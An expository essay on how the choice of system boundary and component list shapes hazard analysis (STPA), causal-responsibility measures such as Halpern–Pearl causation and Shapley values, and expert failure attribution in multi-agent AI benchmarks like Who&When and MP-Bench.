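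One boundary for the image generator included both the model and the filters that check its prompts and pictures. A team might reuse a filter setting that suited a different product and block harmless requests from artists. Testing the image model alone would not reveal this problem.

These studies show that the boundary affects which hazards an analyst finds, but they don't show how dangerous each stage is. For the image generator, the analysts listed 22 unsafe control actions in data preparation, 16 in integration and 9 in use, partly because they examined four control actions in data preparation and three in use. One lead author also did most of the work. Two of the three systems were still research projects, so the hazards are predictions that nobody could yet compare with accident records.

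Rismani and colleagues argue that several narrow boundaries can still cover the whole system, because shared control actions and feedback connect them. This should work if somebody follows the connections, but a person outside every boundary is easy to forget. In their clinical analysis of the sepsis model, Rismani and colleagues left out nurses and parents "for simplicity", so they could not list a nurse silencing an alarm among the unsafe actions.

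### A hospital warning system at three boundaries

To see what the nurse adds, consider an invented system for adult wards. A vendor supplies a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and a display sounds an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A nurse then checks the patient. Each row of this table adds to the one above it:

| Boundary | Hazards that appear | Safeguards that appear | Responsible parties who appear |
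|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | A deteriorating patient has a low score, or a stable patient has a high one | Tests on the records of past patients | The vendor's developers |
| Model, display and nurse | A real alarm goes unanswered among false ones, or the nurse takes an old score for a current one | A time beside each score, and a second nurse who gets any unanswered alarm | The display's designers, the nurse and the ward manager |
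| Hospital, vendor and updates | The scores change after an update but the alarm threshold doesn't, or the ward has too few nurses for its alarms | Notice of every update, a trial on the hospital's own records, and a way to restore the old version | The vendor's release team, the hospital's IT staff, and the managers who set staffing and signed the contract |

Moving from the first boundary to the second can reverse a judgment about what is safer. Suppose 10 of the hospital's 500 patients deteriorate each day. The system raises an alarm for 9 of them, and for 49 patients who are stable. If nurses respond in time to two-thirds of all alarms, 6 of the 10 get help. The vendor then lowers the threshold, so that the system catches all 10 but raises 98 false alarms. Judged alone, the model looks safer because it misses fewer patients, but the nurses now face 108 alarms a day instead of 58. If they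 respond in time to only half, 5 patients get help instead of 6. Someone who tests the model alone can count the false alarms, but can't tell how many are too many, because that depends on how the nurses respond.

The third boundary matters when the vendor changes something. Suppose a new version of the model ranks patients more accurately but gives lower scores overall, so a patient who would have scored 75 now scores 60. The hospital's alarm still sounds at 70, so when that patient deteriorates one night, no alarm sounds and nobody comes.

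An analyst who considers only the model may find no fault, because the model ranked this patient among the most urgent. One who includes the display and the nurse will see that the display applied its threshold correctly, and may criticise the nurse for relying on an alarm that did not sound. One who also includes the vendor and the hospital's managers would naturally ask whether the vendor announced the change and whether anyone at the hospital tested it. The same death could therefore be blamed on nobody, on the nurse, or on the people who managed the update.

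As with the online shop's refund, some facts don't depend on where the boundary is drawn. The score was 60, the threshold was 70, and the old version would have sounded the alarm.

A careful analyst can also recover part of what a narrow boundary leaves out. If the system is the model alone, tired nurses and an outdated threshold are among the conditions in its environment that turn a hazard into harm. The vendor can't remove these conditions, but it can write assumptions of use that rule them out, as suppliers of car components do. The hospital then has to meet those assumptions, and the hazard can still cause harm if nobody there reads the document.

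### Repeating the analysis

Williams and Yampolskiy recommend repeating parts of the analysis with different boundaries between the AI, the system and the environment, rather than looking for the one right boundary. They also recommend varying the *target*, meaning the thing the AI's output affects. In a chemical plant, the target could be a signal inside the computer, the electrical output of a controller, the movement of a valve, the flow of liquid through it, or the reaction further downstream. An error that seems trivial when described as a wrong signal may be easier to recognize as a possible explosion when described as a change in the reaction.

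For each target, the analyst estimates the most damage that a malicious person in control of the AI could do. The analyst also rates the risk of a system accident from Perrow's two properties, coupling and complexity. Their example of a robot vacuum cleaner has two targets:

| Target | Greatest damage | Risk of a system accident |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's movement around the home | $200 | Medium |
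| How clean the floor is | $0 | Low |

Their rules for a medium risk are to reduce the complexity around the AI and add central control, such as an app that shows where the robot is. An analyst who considered only whether the floors get cleaned would have skipped this advice.

Williams and Yampolskiy's own list was also too short. A footnote describes a similar robot that became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who was in pain and needed paramedics to get free. They admit that they hadn't expected this much harm. They had thought of the robot falling down stairs, killing a very small pet and swallowing a valuable object, but not of hair. It might have been useful to add a third target covering anything the suction can take hold of.

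The estimate of the greatest damage also depends on a boundary, because the analyst must decide how many other failures to include. Williams and Yampolskiy imagine a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. One analyst might say that if it failed, the plant would lose a day's production, because a backup would take over. Another might assume that the backup fails too, and predict the loss of the reactor core. A third might assume that the containment also fails, and predict harm to millions of people. No measurement of the cooling component will settle how many other failures to include.

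Repeating the analysis is still a sensible precaution, because it makes one badly chosen boundary less likely to hide a serious hazard. If the answers are very different, the analyst also learns that the choice matters. But somebody has to choose which boundaries and targets to try.

### How wide is too wide?

A wide boundary has no natural stopping point. The hospital's nurses work under a budget, which depends on the government, which depends on voters. A regulator may have approved the software, and a nursing school taught the nurses how to respond to alarms. All of them have some influence on whether a patient gets help. In 2026, researchers drew the system boundary around an entire AI developer.

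The boundary is usually drawn where control ends, but in the hospital it isn't clear whose control that means. The vendor controls the updates, and the hospital controls the staffing and the alarm threshold. If each analyses only what it controls, both could miss the mismatch between the new scores and the old threshold. If they work together, the boundary can include everything they both control, but no single designer can act on everything the analysis finds. The rental company and the ferry operator were in the same position, and probably had no reason to talk to each other before the cars stopped working.

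Some things should stay outside the boundary because nobody controls them. A flu epidemic, for example, may fill the wards and double the number of alarms. No requirement can prevent an epidemic, but the analyst can ask whether the hospital would still answer its alarms during one.

Wide analyses also tend to become vague. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards for the whole system and dividing them into more specific ones later. For a whole hospital, one of the ten might be "patients do not receive care in time", which applies to any hospital and isn't useful until an analyst works out the details, which takes time. In the image generator study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each boundary, even with deliberately simple diagrams.

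Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the system so that a narrow boundary is good enough. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of air traffic control. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and strictly limited how controllers hand over aircraft between them. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. This is close to what Simon called near-decomposability, except that people created it on purpose. The hospital could do something similar by blocking every update until its staff have tested the threshold, so that the vendor could not change the model and alter the alarms unnoticed.

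A wider boundary also brings in more people who could have prevented an accident. Rismani and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an analyst can trace a misdiagnosis back through the control structure to the data, the model, the doctor's understanding, or a combination of them. Dobbe, following Leveson, warns that blame gets in the way of safety, since people who fear it stop reporting problems. Both can be right, but a diagram of who controlled what doesn't show who deserves the most blame. For example, it may include the nurse and the hospital's managers without showing that the managers had months to fix the problem and the nurse had only minutes.

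### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees and failure mode analysis, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about, and only STPA found the cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

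That last kind of test is impressive, because the analysts couldn't work backwards from the answer. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves, and the evidence they cite is presentations at MIT's own workshops on it. Their examples don't all favour STPA either. In one, aircraft batteries malfunctioned in 2013, and the valves that should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft had no power because the battery fault had also shut down their supply. Leveson and Thomas count this among problems that weren't caused by the failure of individual components, although a battery plainly failed. An engineer doing an ordinary failure mode analysis might well have found the problem by asking what else would stop working if the battery did.

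Many comparisons also confuse the effect of the method with the effect of the boundary. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the sepsis model alone could find acceptable accuracy and miss the doctor who trusts the model too much. They are right, but the audit would miss the doctor because its boundary excludes the doctor. An analyst could put "doctor" in a failure mode table and write "misreads the alarm" beside it. STPA makes the doctor harder to forget, because the control structure must include someone who receives the alarm and acts on it. A fair comparison still has to apply both methods to the same system.

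Even in a fair test, the older methods might find some hazards that STPA misses. An analyst using STPA starts from control actions and could overlook a part that can break but plays no obvious role in control. Someone who goes through every component will reach it eventually.

The older methods also make it easier to estimate how often something will happen, which STPA doesn't do. For its warning system, the hospital could use a fault tree to decide whether the display needs a second power supply, and STPA to find out why a nurse might not answer a working alarm.

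## Do measures of responsibility depend on the division?

Engineers use fault trees to estimate, before any accident, how often a component will fail. After an accident, people want to know how much of the harm was due to each component. Computer scientists and game theorists have proposed formulas for calculating this. The formulas measure causal responsibility, not moral or legal responsibility, and each requires a list of components or events as input.

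### Causes in a model

Courts often use the *but-for* test, under which an act is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The test fails when there is more than enough cause. If lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire, then removing only one of them would not have prevented it, so under the test neither counts as a cause.

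Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more careful definition. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) explains it with an example about a fire. A *causal model* is a list of variables with equations for how they depend on each other. In the example, the variables are lightning, match and fire, and according to the equation, the fire happens if there is lightning or a match. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we set a variable by hand and work out the rest from the equations.

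Roughly, an event is an *actual cause* of a harm if the harm would have depended on it in some variation of the circumstances. The lightning is a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the arsonist had stayed at home. In that variation, the event must still produce the harm even if we return any of the other variables to their actual values.

Halpern and Hitchcock consider the equations objective, because once someone has picked the variables, experiments could in principle show which equations are right. The choice of variables is partly subjective. A traffic engineer may say that bad road design caused a car crash, while a sociologist may name the pub where the driver got drunk. Both can be right, because they have different variables in mind.

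### Two rocks and a bottle

In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown.

A simple model has three variables: Suzy throws, Billy throws, and the bottle breaks. The children play identical roles in this model, so both throws are causes. A more detailed model adds two variables that represent whether each child's rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock hits only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.

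In the detailed model, Billy's throw is no longer a cause. To make the bottle's breaking depend on his throw, we have to imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and the definition requires the bottle to break even when we hold that fact fixed. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle doesn't break.

Both models have correct equations, so the verdict on Billy depends on whether the model lists the hits. Most people would prefer the detailed model, because it includes a relevant fact that the simple one omits. This suggests an investigator should keep adding detail until the answer is right.

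### Can the answer keep changing?

Adding detail to a model doesn't always settle whether A is a cause of B. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2018) proves that adding variables can switch the answer between no and yes endlessly, even if no addition changes the relations among the variables already in the model.

For example, a hospital may have its lights on and its backup battery charged. In a model with only these two variables, neither affects the other, so the charged battery is not a cause of the lights being on. If the model also includes the mains supply, which is working, the charged battery counts as a cause even though nobody used it, because the lights would have depended on it if the mains had failed.

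Next, we add a sensor that connects the battery when it detects a mains failure. If the sensor misses a failure, the battery isn't connected and the lights go out. If it gives a false alarm, it connects the charged battery to the live mains, which blows a fuse, and the lights also go out. To make the lights depend on the battery, we have to imagine a mains failure. But the sensor actually showed that the mains was working, and if we restore that reading, the sensor misses the imagined failure and the lights go out despite the charged battery. We could also imagine a different sensor reading, but the definition must still hold if we undo only the mains failure, and that leaves a false alarm and a blown fuse. So the battery is no longer a cause.

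It would become a cause again if the description included another rare fault that only a charged battery could cover, and would stop being one if the description then included another safeguard that can misfire, even though the hospital itself would be the same throughout.

Halpern calls the result "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters much in practice, because added detail turns a non-cause into a cause only when we imagine something abnormal, such as a mains failure. If we consider only variations at least as normal as what happened, and treat any departure of a new variable from its expected value as abnormal, added detail can never turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause. It can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as it did with Billy's throw. A combination of events can become a cause and then stop being one, but it can't become a cause again.

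Halpern and Hitchcock offer two more practical signs that a model has enough variables. The first is that the verdict stays the same as the model gets larger. If it keeps switching, a lawyer could fairly object to a model that stops at a convenient point. The second is that new variables only fill in existing causal paths. Adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire changes nothing important. Adding the hits to the rock example creates a new path, from Suzy's throw to whether Billy's rock hits, which changes the verdict. They present this as an intuition and leave the exact conditions to future research.

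The condition about normality is precise, but it requires a judgment about what is normal. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) admits that a modeller could make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable standard of normality. He suggests taking the standard from statistics, moral rules or the law. If a seat belt breaks in a crash, for example, it matters whether the belt met the legal strength requirement. This approach is harder to apply to a language model because there is often no agreed standard for its output.

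### How far from decisive?

On this definition, an event either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a *degree of responsibility*. It is 0 for an event that is not a cause, and otherwise

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this event alone. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the score is 1. After an 11–0 win, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6. The scores need not add up to 1.

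Suppose a car with one camera hits a pedestrian. The detection system missed the pedestrian, and the brake controller was broken and would have ignored any command. Either failure alone was enough to cause the crash. It takes one change, a working detection system, to make the controller's failure decisive, so k is 1 and the controller scores 1/2. By the same reasoning, the detection system also scores 1/2.

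Now suppose an investigator looks inside the detection system and finds a dirty lens and a wrong software setting, either of which alone would have hidden the pedestrian. If these two failures replace "the detection system" on the list, both must change before the controller is decisive. The controller's score therefore drops to 1/3, although it was just as broken as before. If the investigator keeps "the detection system missed the pedestrian" as a variable alongside the two new ones, the score returns to 1/2, because changing that one variable is again enough.

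Further detail affects the scores only when the causes present are more than enough to produce the outcome. If the crash had required both the controller fault and the missed pedestrian, each would have scored 1, and dividing either into further necessary steps would not have changed those scores.

The drop to 1/3 makes sense for an engineer who wants to know how many other repairs would be needed before a new controller could have prevented the crash. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score to measure fault tolerance. If a component scores 1/3 for keeping a system working, it has enough backup that the system can survive any two failures. But the score is an odd measure of blame, because the controller's maker looks better when somebody else's product has two faults instead of one, or when an investigator describes one fault as two.

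Even with a fixed list of components, the score can depend on which values the components may take. In an example from Halpern, one voter controls a block of 8 votes and another a block of 3, and both support the winner. If blocks can't be split, the smaller voter makes no difference and scores 0. If they can, the larger voter could have divided the block 4–4, making the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter scores 1/2 even though the actual votes are the same. Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as halving the score for each change needed. That would alter the scores, but the number of changes needed, k, would still depend on the list.

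### Sharing out one harm

Many people want shares that add up to the whole, like the percentages of fault that juries sometimes set. The best-known formula for this is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation among players in a game. For an accident, the players are the failures. Imagine the failures happening one at a time, in every possible order, and each time charge the harm to the failure that completes it. A failure's share is the fraction of the orders in which it is charged. In general, if v(S) is the result that a set of players S produces, player i among n players gets

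φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S.

The Shapley value isn't arbitrary. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) sets out that it is the only rule with these four properties: the shares add up to the total, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, interchangeable players get equal shares, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

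Suppose an accident requires a model error, a sensor fault and an inattentive operator. There are six possible orders of the three failures, and each failure comes last in two of them, so each gets 1/3. But the model has a perception stage, which recognises objects, and a planning stage, which decides what to do. If both stages made errors and the accident required both, there are four failures and 24 orders, and each failure comes last in six. Each failure now gets 1/4, so the model's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the operator's falls from 1/3 to 1/4, although the operator's behaviour is the same in both cases.

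This happens because the rule gives interchangeable players the same share. The rule seems fair, but it means that every necessary item on the list counts equally, however large or small it is.

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give an example from credit scoring, where lenders use Shapley values to explain a model's decisions. An applicant has 40 payments more than three months late and no other late payments. A lender can record this as "0 short delays, 40 long delays" or as "40 delays in total, 40 of them long". Both records contain the same information and produce the same score. In the paper's simplified formula, any nonzero number is enough to raise the score to its maximum. With the first record, the long delays and the applicant's income each get a share of 1/2. With the second, the total delays, the long delays and the income each get 1/3, so the payment history's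 share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Larger experiments have found similar effects in *SHAP*, a popular method that uses Shapley values to explain predictions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that merging racial categories shifted importance from race to other features, which could help someone hide discrimination. That experiment trained a new classifier for each set of categories, so the model changed as well as the description. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sorted age into bands. This changed the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but materially changed the explanation in a large majority of them.

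### Fixing the groups first

The *Owen value* is a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members. If perception and planning form one group, there are again three parties to the accident, so the AI gets 1/3, with 1/6 for each stage. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) reaches the same total by merging the members of a group into one player. When all n players are necessary, a merged group of c players gets 1/(n − c + 1), which here is 1/(4 − 2 + 1), or 1/3.

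This prevents anyone from raising the AI's share by describing it in more detail, but only once somebody has decided that perception and planning belong together. The sensor's maker might sell the perception software along with the sensor, which would be a good reason to group those two instead. Someone interested in human error might put all the equipment in one group:

| Division of the same accident | AI model | Sensor | Operator |
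|---|---|---|---|
| Model, sensor, operator | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Perception, planning, sensor, operator | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The same four, with perception and planning grouped | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The same four, with perception and sensor grouped | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| The same four, with all equipment grouped | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The operator's share ranges from 1/4 to 1/2, and every row is calculated correctly. Chen and colleagues use knowledge of the field to choose their groups, which works well for late payments because nobody doubts that they belong together. After an accident, the parties have money at stake and will probably disagree about the groups.

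Basteck and Huettner prove that, under the Shapley value, a group of players can't increase its total share by shifting credit among its members, as long as this doesn't affect what outsiders contribute. But their proof assumes a fixed list of players, so it doesn't rule out increasing the total share by dividing one player into two.

Even once the list and the groups are fixed, we still have to decide what to compare each component with. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, calculated Shapley values for teams of AI agents in several ways. In teams with a coordinating agent, removing agents concentrated importance on a few roles, such as the coordinator, while replacing each agent's model with a different one spread it much more evenly. On a scale where 1 means that all agents matter equally, removal scored 0.58 and replacement 0.93. A coordinator may be vital when the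 alternative is no coordinator, but no more important than the other agents when the alternative is a slightly worse one. An accident investigator likewise has to choose whether to ask what would have happened with no operator or with a more attentive one.

### Who chooses the components?

These formulas give exact answers once someone has fixed the components and the comparison, but they don't determine the components. In *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, Jansma (2025) similarly shows mathematically that different decompositions of a system lead to different but equally valid accounts of how its parts interact. The accident above is a three-way interaction on the first list and a four-way interaction on the second. This closely resembles Ladkin's result that an interaction failure on one list can be a component failure on another.

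Halpern regards the dependence on a model as an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. That is fair when one model leaves out a fact, as the simple model of the rocks does, but less helpful when both descriptions are true and complete and differ only in how finely they divide the AI.

One way to choose is to count only those who could have acted differently. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) do this in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, using the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the players. They object to excusing Billy on the grounds that his rock didn't hit, since a rock's failure to hit is not an agent. They argue that if two assassins fire at the same victim without knowing about each other, we hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrives first. Adding variables for the flight of the rocks or the stages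 of a neural network therefore doesn't change the shares.

This removes a lot of arbitrariness, but the shares still depend on how we group people. Suppose the developer of the faulty model had two engineers, either of whom could have stopped its release. If we count the developer as one player, its share is 1/3. If we count the engineers separately, there are four players and the two engineers have a combined share of 1/2. The rule also doesn't identify which component broke, which investigators, like mechanics, need to know even if no component could have chosen to do otherwise.

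Counting legal entities is simpler, since companies are on a public register. But companies can change their boundaries. Under the formula from Flores and colleagues, if the firms that made the model and the sensor merge, their combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the operator's rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The merger could even happen after the accident. Counting legal entities may still be the most practical way to divide a bill, but the resulting shares depend on ownership as well as causation.

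An investigator could instead report several divisions, much as Williams and Yampolskiy recommend repeating a hazard analysis with different boundaries. Across the divisions in the table, the AI's share would range from 1/3 to 1/2. But the investigator would have to decide how finely to divide the system, because finer divisions can widen that range. Dividing the model into ten necessary steps raises its share to 10/12 (83%), while dividing the sensor into ten instead lowers it to 1/12 (8%).

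Halpern remarks that adding a variable to a model commits us to being able to change it separately, which helps limit the range of reasonable divisions. Perception and planning are reasonable components if engineers could have corrected one without changing the other. If the car uses a single network that turns images directly into steering commands, there may be no separate planning stage to correct, and listing one would inflate the AI's share of responsibility.

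Averaging over the divisions would not help. Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame* by averaging over models, weighting each model by how likely the person who acted thought it was. If one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and nobody knows which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This is sensible when people are unsure of the facts, but the lists with three and four components are both true descriptions of the accident, so we can't weight them by how likely each is to be the right one.

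Some findings do not change with the division. Preventing any one of the model's error, the sensor fault or the operator's inattention would have prevented the accident, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on every list in the table that includes it. An investigator can report this without deciding how finely to divide the AI, but it does not help determine how to split the damages.

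## Can experts agree on which component failed?

Formulas such as the Shapley value need a list of the components that failed. After a real failure, someone has to identify those components, a task researchers call *failure attribution*. Two competent people may identify different components, even if they agree on how to divide the system.

### Fixing captions by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captioned photographs using three separately trained components. A visual detector listed words that seemed to match the photograph, with a score for each. A language model turned the words into 500 possible captions, without access to the photograph. A reranker then compared the captions with the photograph and chose one.

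The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender in it. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model had used the word in an absurd sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. All three components were partly at fault, and Nushi and colleagues saw no way to separate their effects on the final mistake.

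Researchers can measure how much a component matters by improving it and checking how the system's output changes, but improving a trained component takes a lot of work. So the researchers paid people online to simulate the improvement. For 1,000 photographs, workers corrected the detector's word lists, deleted captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers put each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components, and had workers rate the new captions.

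| What people fixed | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most, but fixing the reranker helped more. This result is useful for deciding which component to improve, but it doesn't show that the reranker was most to blame. The reranker comes last, so a person doing its job can reject a bad caption whatever caused it. But that person can only choose from the ten captions provided, and for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no good caption among them.

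Some fixes made the captions worse. Correcting the detector's list of activities slightly reduced the share of satisfactory captions, because the language model couldn't always build a sensible sentence from the correct words. It produced, for example, "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the computer from the list, the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. An investigator who asked only whether fixing the detector would have led to a good caption would not blame the detector, even though it had made a mistake. Sculley and colleagues described this kind of entanglement between components.

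Averaged over 1,000 photographs, the components look almost independent, much more so than in individual captions. The gains from fixing each of the three components separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 gained by fixing all three together. This may be because interactions that helped in some cases cancelled others that did harm. The averages are useful for planning next year's improvements, but not for finding out what went wrong with the blender.

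### One decisive error

Many newer AI systems are teams of agents with different instructions. The agents take turns, so the log of a run is a numbered list of steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 such teams, with each run labelled with the agent and the step at fault. An algorithm assembled the teams that produced 126 of the runs, and those logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

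*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the shorter runs. A user wanted to know how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, according to Wikipedia. An agent acting as a recycling expert repeatedly failed to find the price of a bottle there. A second agent, the validation expert, then used an assumed price. It later noted that the team should check Wikipedia again, but the run ended with a wrong answer based on the assumed price.

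Xia and colleagues place the *decisive error* at the assumed price, so the validation expert is the culprit. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by imagining a correction. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A step is a decisive error if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that step corrected) = 0.

A step qualifies under the but-for test if correcting it would have prevented the failure. The steps before the correction stay as they were, and the later ones change to fit it. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

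Which mistake counts as decisive depends on what happens to the steps after the corrected one. Zhang and colleagues say that these are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that removes every later mistake, then correcting the first serious mistake will nearly always make the run succeed, and the definition just picks the first serious mistake. If the later mistakes stay, a run with two independent fatal mistakes has no decisive error, because correcting only one of them isn't enough. In the bottle case, we would also need to know whether a better search could have found the price. If it could, the recycling expert made the earlier decisive error.

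The three experts who labelled the runs worked in a different order from the definition. Following their guidelines, they first chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, then a step by that agent. Suppose a researcher agent makes a small but fatal slip at step 2, and a writer agent makes a glaring one at step 5. The researcher fits the definition, but experts following the guidelines would probably choose the writer. The guidelines also allowed for "some subjectivity". They required the experts to name one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, which is partly why every run in Who&When has exactly one culprit.

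The experts divided the runs among themselves and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. They discussed the uncertain ones until they all agreed, then checked each other's work. The whole process took about 84 hours, which is a good reason to automate it.

When Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. When it went through the log one step at a time, it named the right step in 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for guessing. As with the captions, the totals were more reliable than the individual verdicts. On the Magentic-One runs, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault.

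### Three experts, many mistakes

Perhaps the low scores say more about the labels than about the models. That is the argument behind MP-Bench, a benchmark that In, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They collected 289 logs and had three experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, examine every log independently. At least one expert marked each of the steps below as a mistake:

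| Experts who marked the step | Share of these steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| Only one | 56.1% |

Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. According to In and colleagues, this is because experts have different ideas of how the team should have done the task. One may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. The researchers conclude that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and that language models scored badly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one.

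The researchers ran each model three times on every log and ranked the steps by how often the model marked them as at fault. They then scored how well this ranking matched the experts', with 1 being a perfect match. On the longer logs, which came from hand-designed teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter logs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31.

These results don't show why the earlier scores were low, because the labels, the scoring and most of the models all changed at once. A model is also more likely to be scored as correct when several steps are acceptable. A fairer test would score the same predictions about the same logs twice, first against a single agreed answer and then against everything the three experts marked.

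The figure of 60% is also a poor estimate of how often experts disagree about which mistake decided the outcome. Their instructions were to mark every incorrect action, including repetitions of the same mistake, but not to identify the decisive one. Two experts could list quite different minor mistakes and still agree on the one that mattered. The true rate of disagreement about the decisive mistake could nonetheless be high.

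### A verifier's duty

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) reports more encouraging results from a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. Three experts named one responsible component and one step for each run. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step.

These figures are values of *Krippendorff's alpha*, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

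alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a team has four agents and the experts blame each equally often, two people guessing at random would disagree 75% of the time, so an alpha of 0.72 means that the experts disagree about 21% of the time (0.28 × 0.75). With 20 equally likely steps, an alpha of 0.64 would mean disagreeing about 34% of the time, if naming a neighbouring step counts as disagreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. By that standard, the component labels (0.72) support tentative conclusions, and the step labels (0.64) fall just short.

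The experts then discussed the uncertain cases until the labels were unanimous. Their agreement is weak evidence that each run had only one culprit, since people who must produce a single answer will usually find one. Chen and colleagues also don't report how many runs more than one person labelled in the first round, which matters because alpha depends on those runs alone.

Their experts had better evidence than a Who&When log, which records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If an agent uses the wrong price, a reader may not be able to tell whether it ignored the right one or never saw it. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably identify what caused the failure from such a log. They also tested this on their own runs by hiding the agents' inputs and the system description from a language model while keeping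 the same labels. The model's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for the component and from 30% to 17% for the step. This is good evidence that some failures look ambiguous only because information is missing.

Chen and colleagues also defined the failing step differently, as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's job into account. Suppose a researcher agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier agent, whose job is to catch such errors, misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the team could have recovered until then. Under the definition in Who&When, the researcher is to blame, because the invented fact was the first error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

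So the two benchmarks can give different correct answers for one run, even when the log is complete. Both rules are defensible, since the first identifies where the trouble began and the second identifies the last safeguard that should have stopped it. Official accident investigators have to make the same choice. Because the answer depends on the rule, a high alpha can result from experts sharing a clear rule as well as from the facts being clear. Three experts who have all learned to blame the verifier will agree with each other, as would three who have all learned to blame the researcher.

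### When no single correction is enough

Some failed runs have no single component at fault, so better logs can't identify one. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When in which a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short computer program. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's symbols. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution from them, and the team answered "k" instead of a backtick. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped, but neither correction alone would have been enough.

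Wang and colleagues therefore extend the definition to runs that no single correction would fix. In those runs, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most, which here is step 12. To estimate this, they correct the steps one after another from the beginning, leave the rest of the log unchanged, and have a language model predict the result. Each step gets credit for the improvement its correction adds to the earlier ones. The Shapley value would average this credit over every possible order, but Wang and colleagues use only the order in which the steps happened. That probably favours late steps, because the answer tends to stay wrong until they correct the last serious mistake, whereas Who&When's tie-breaking rule favours early steps.

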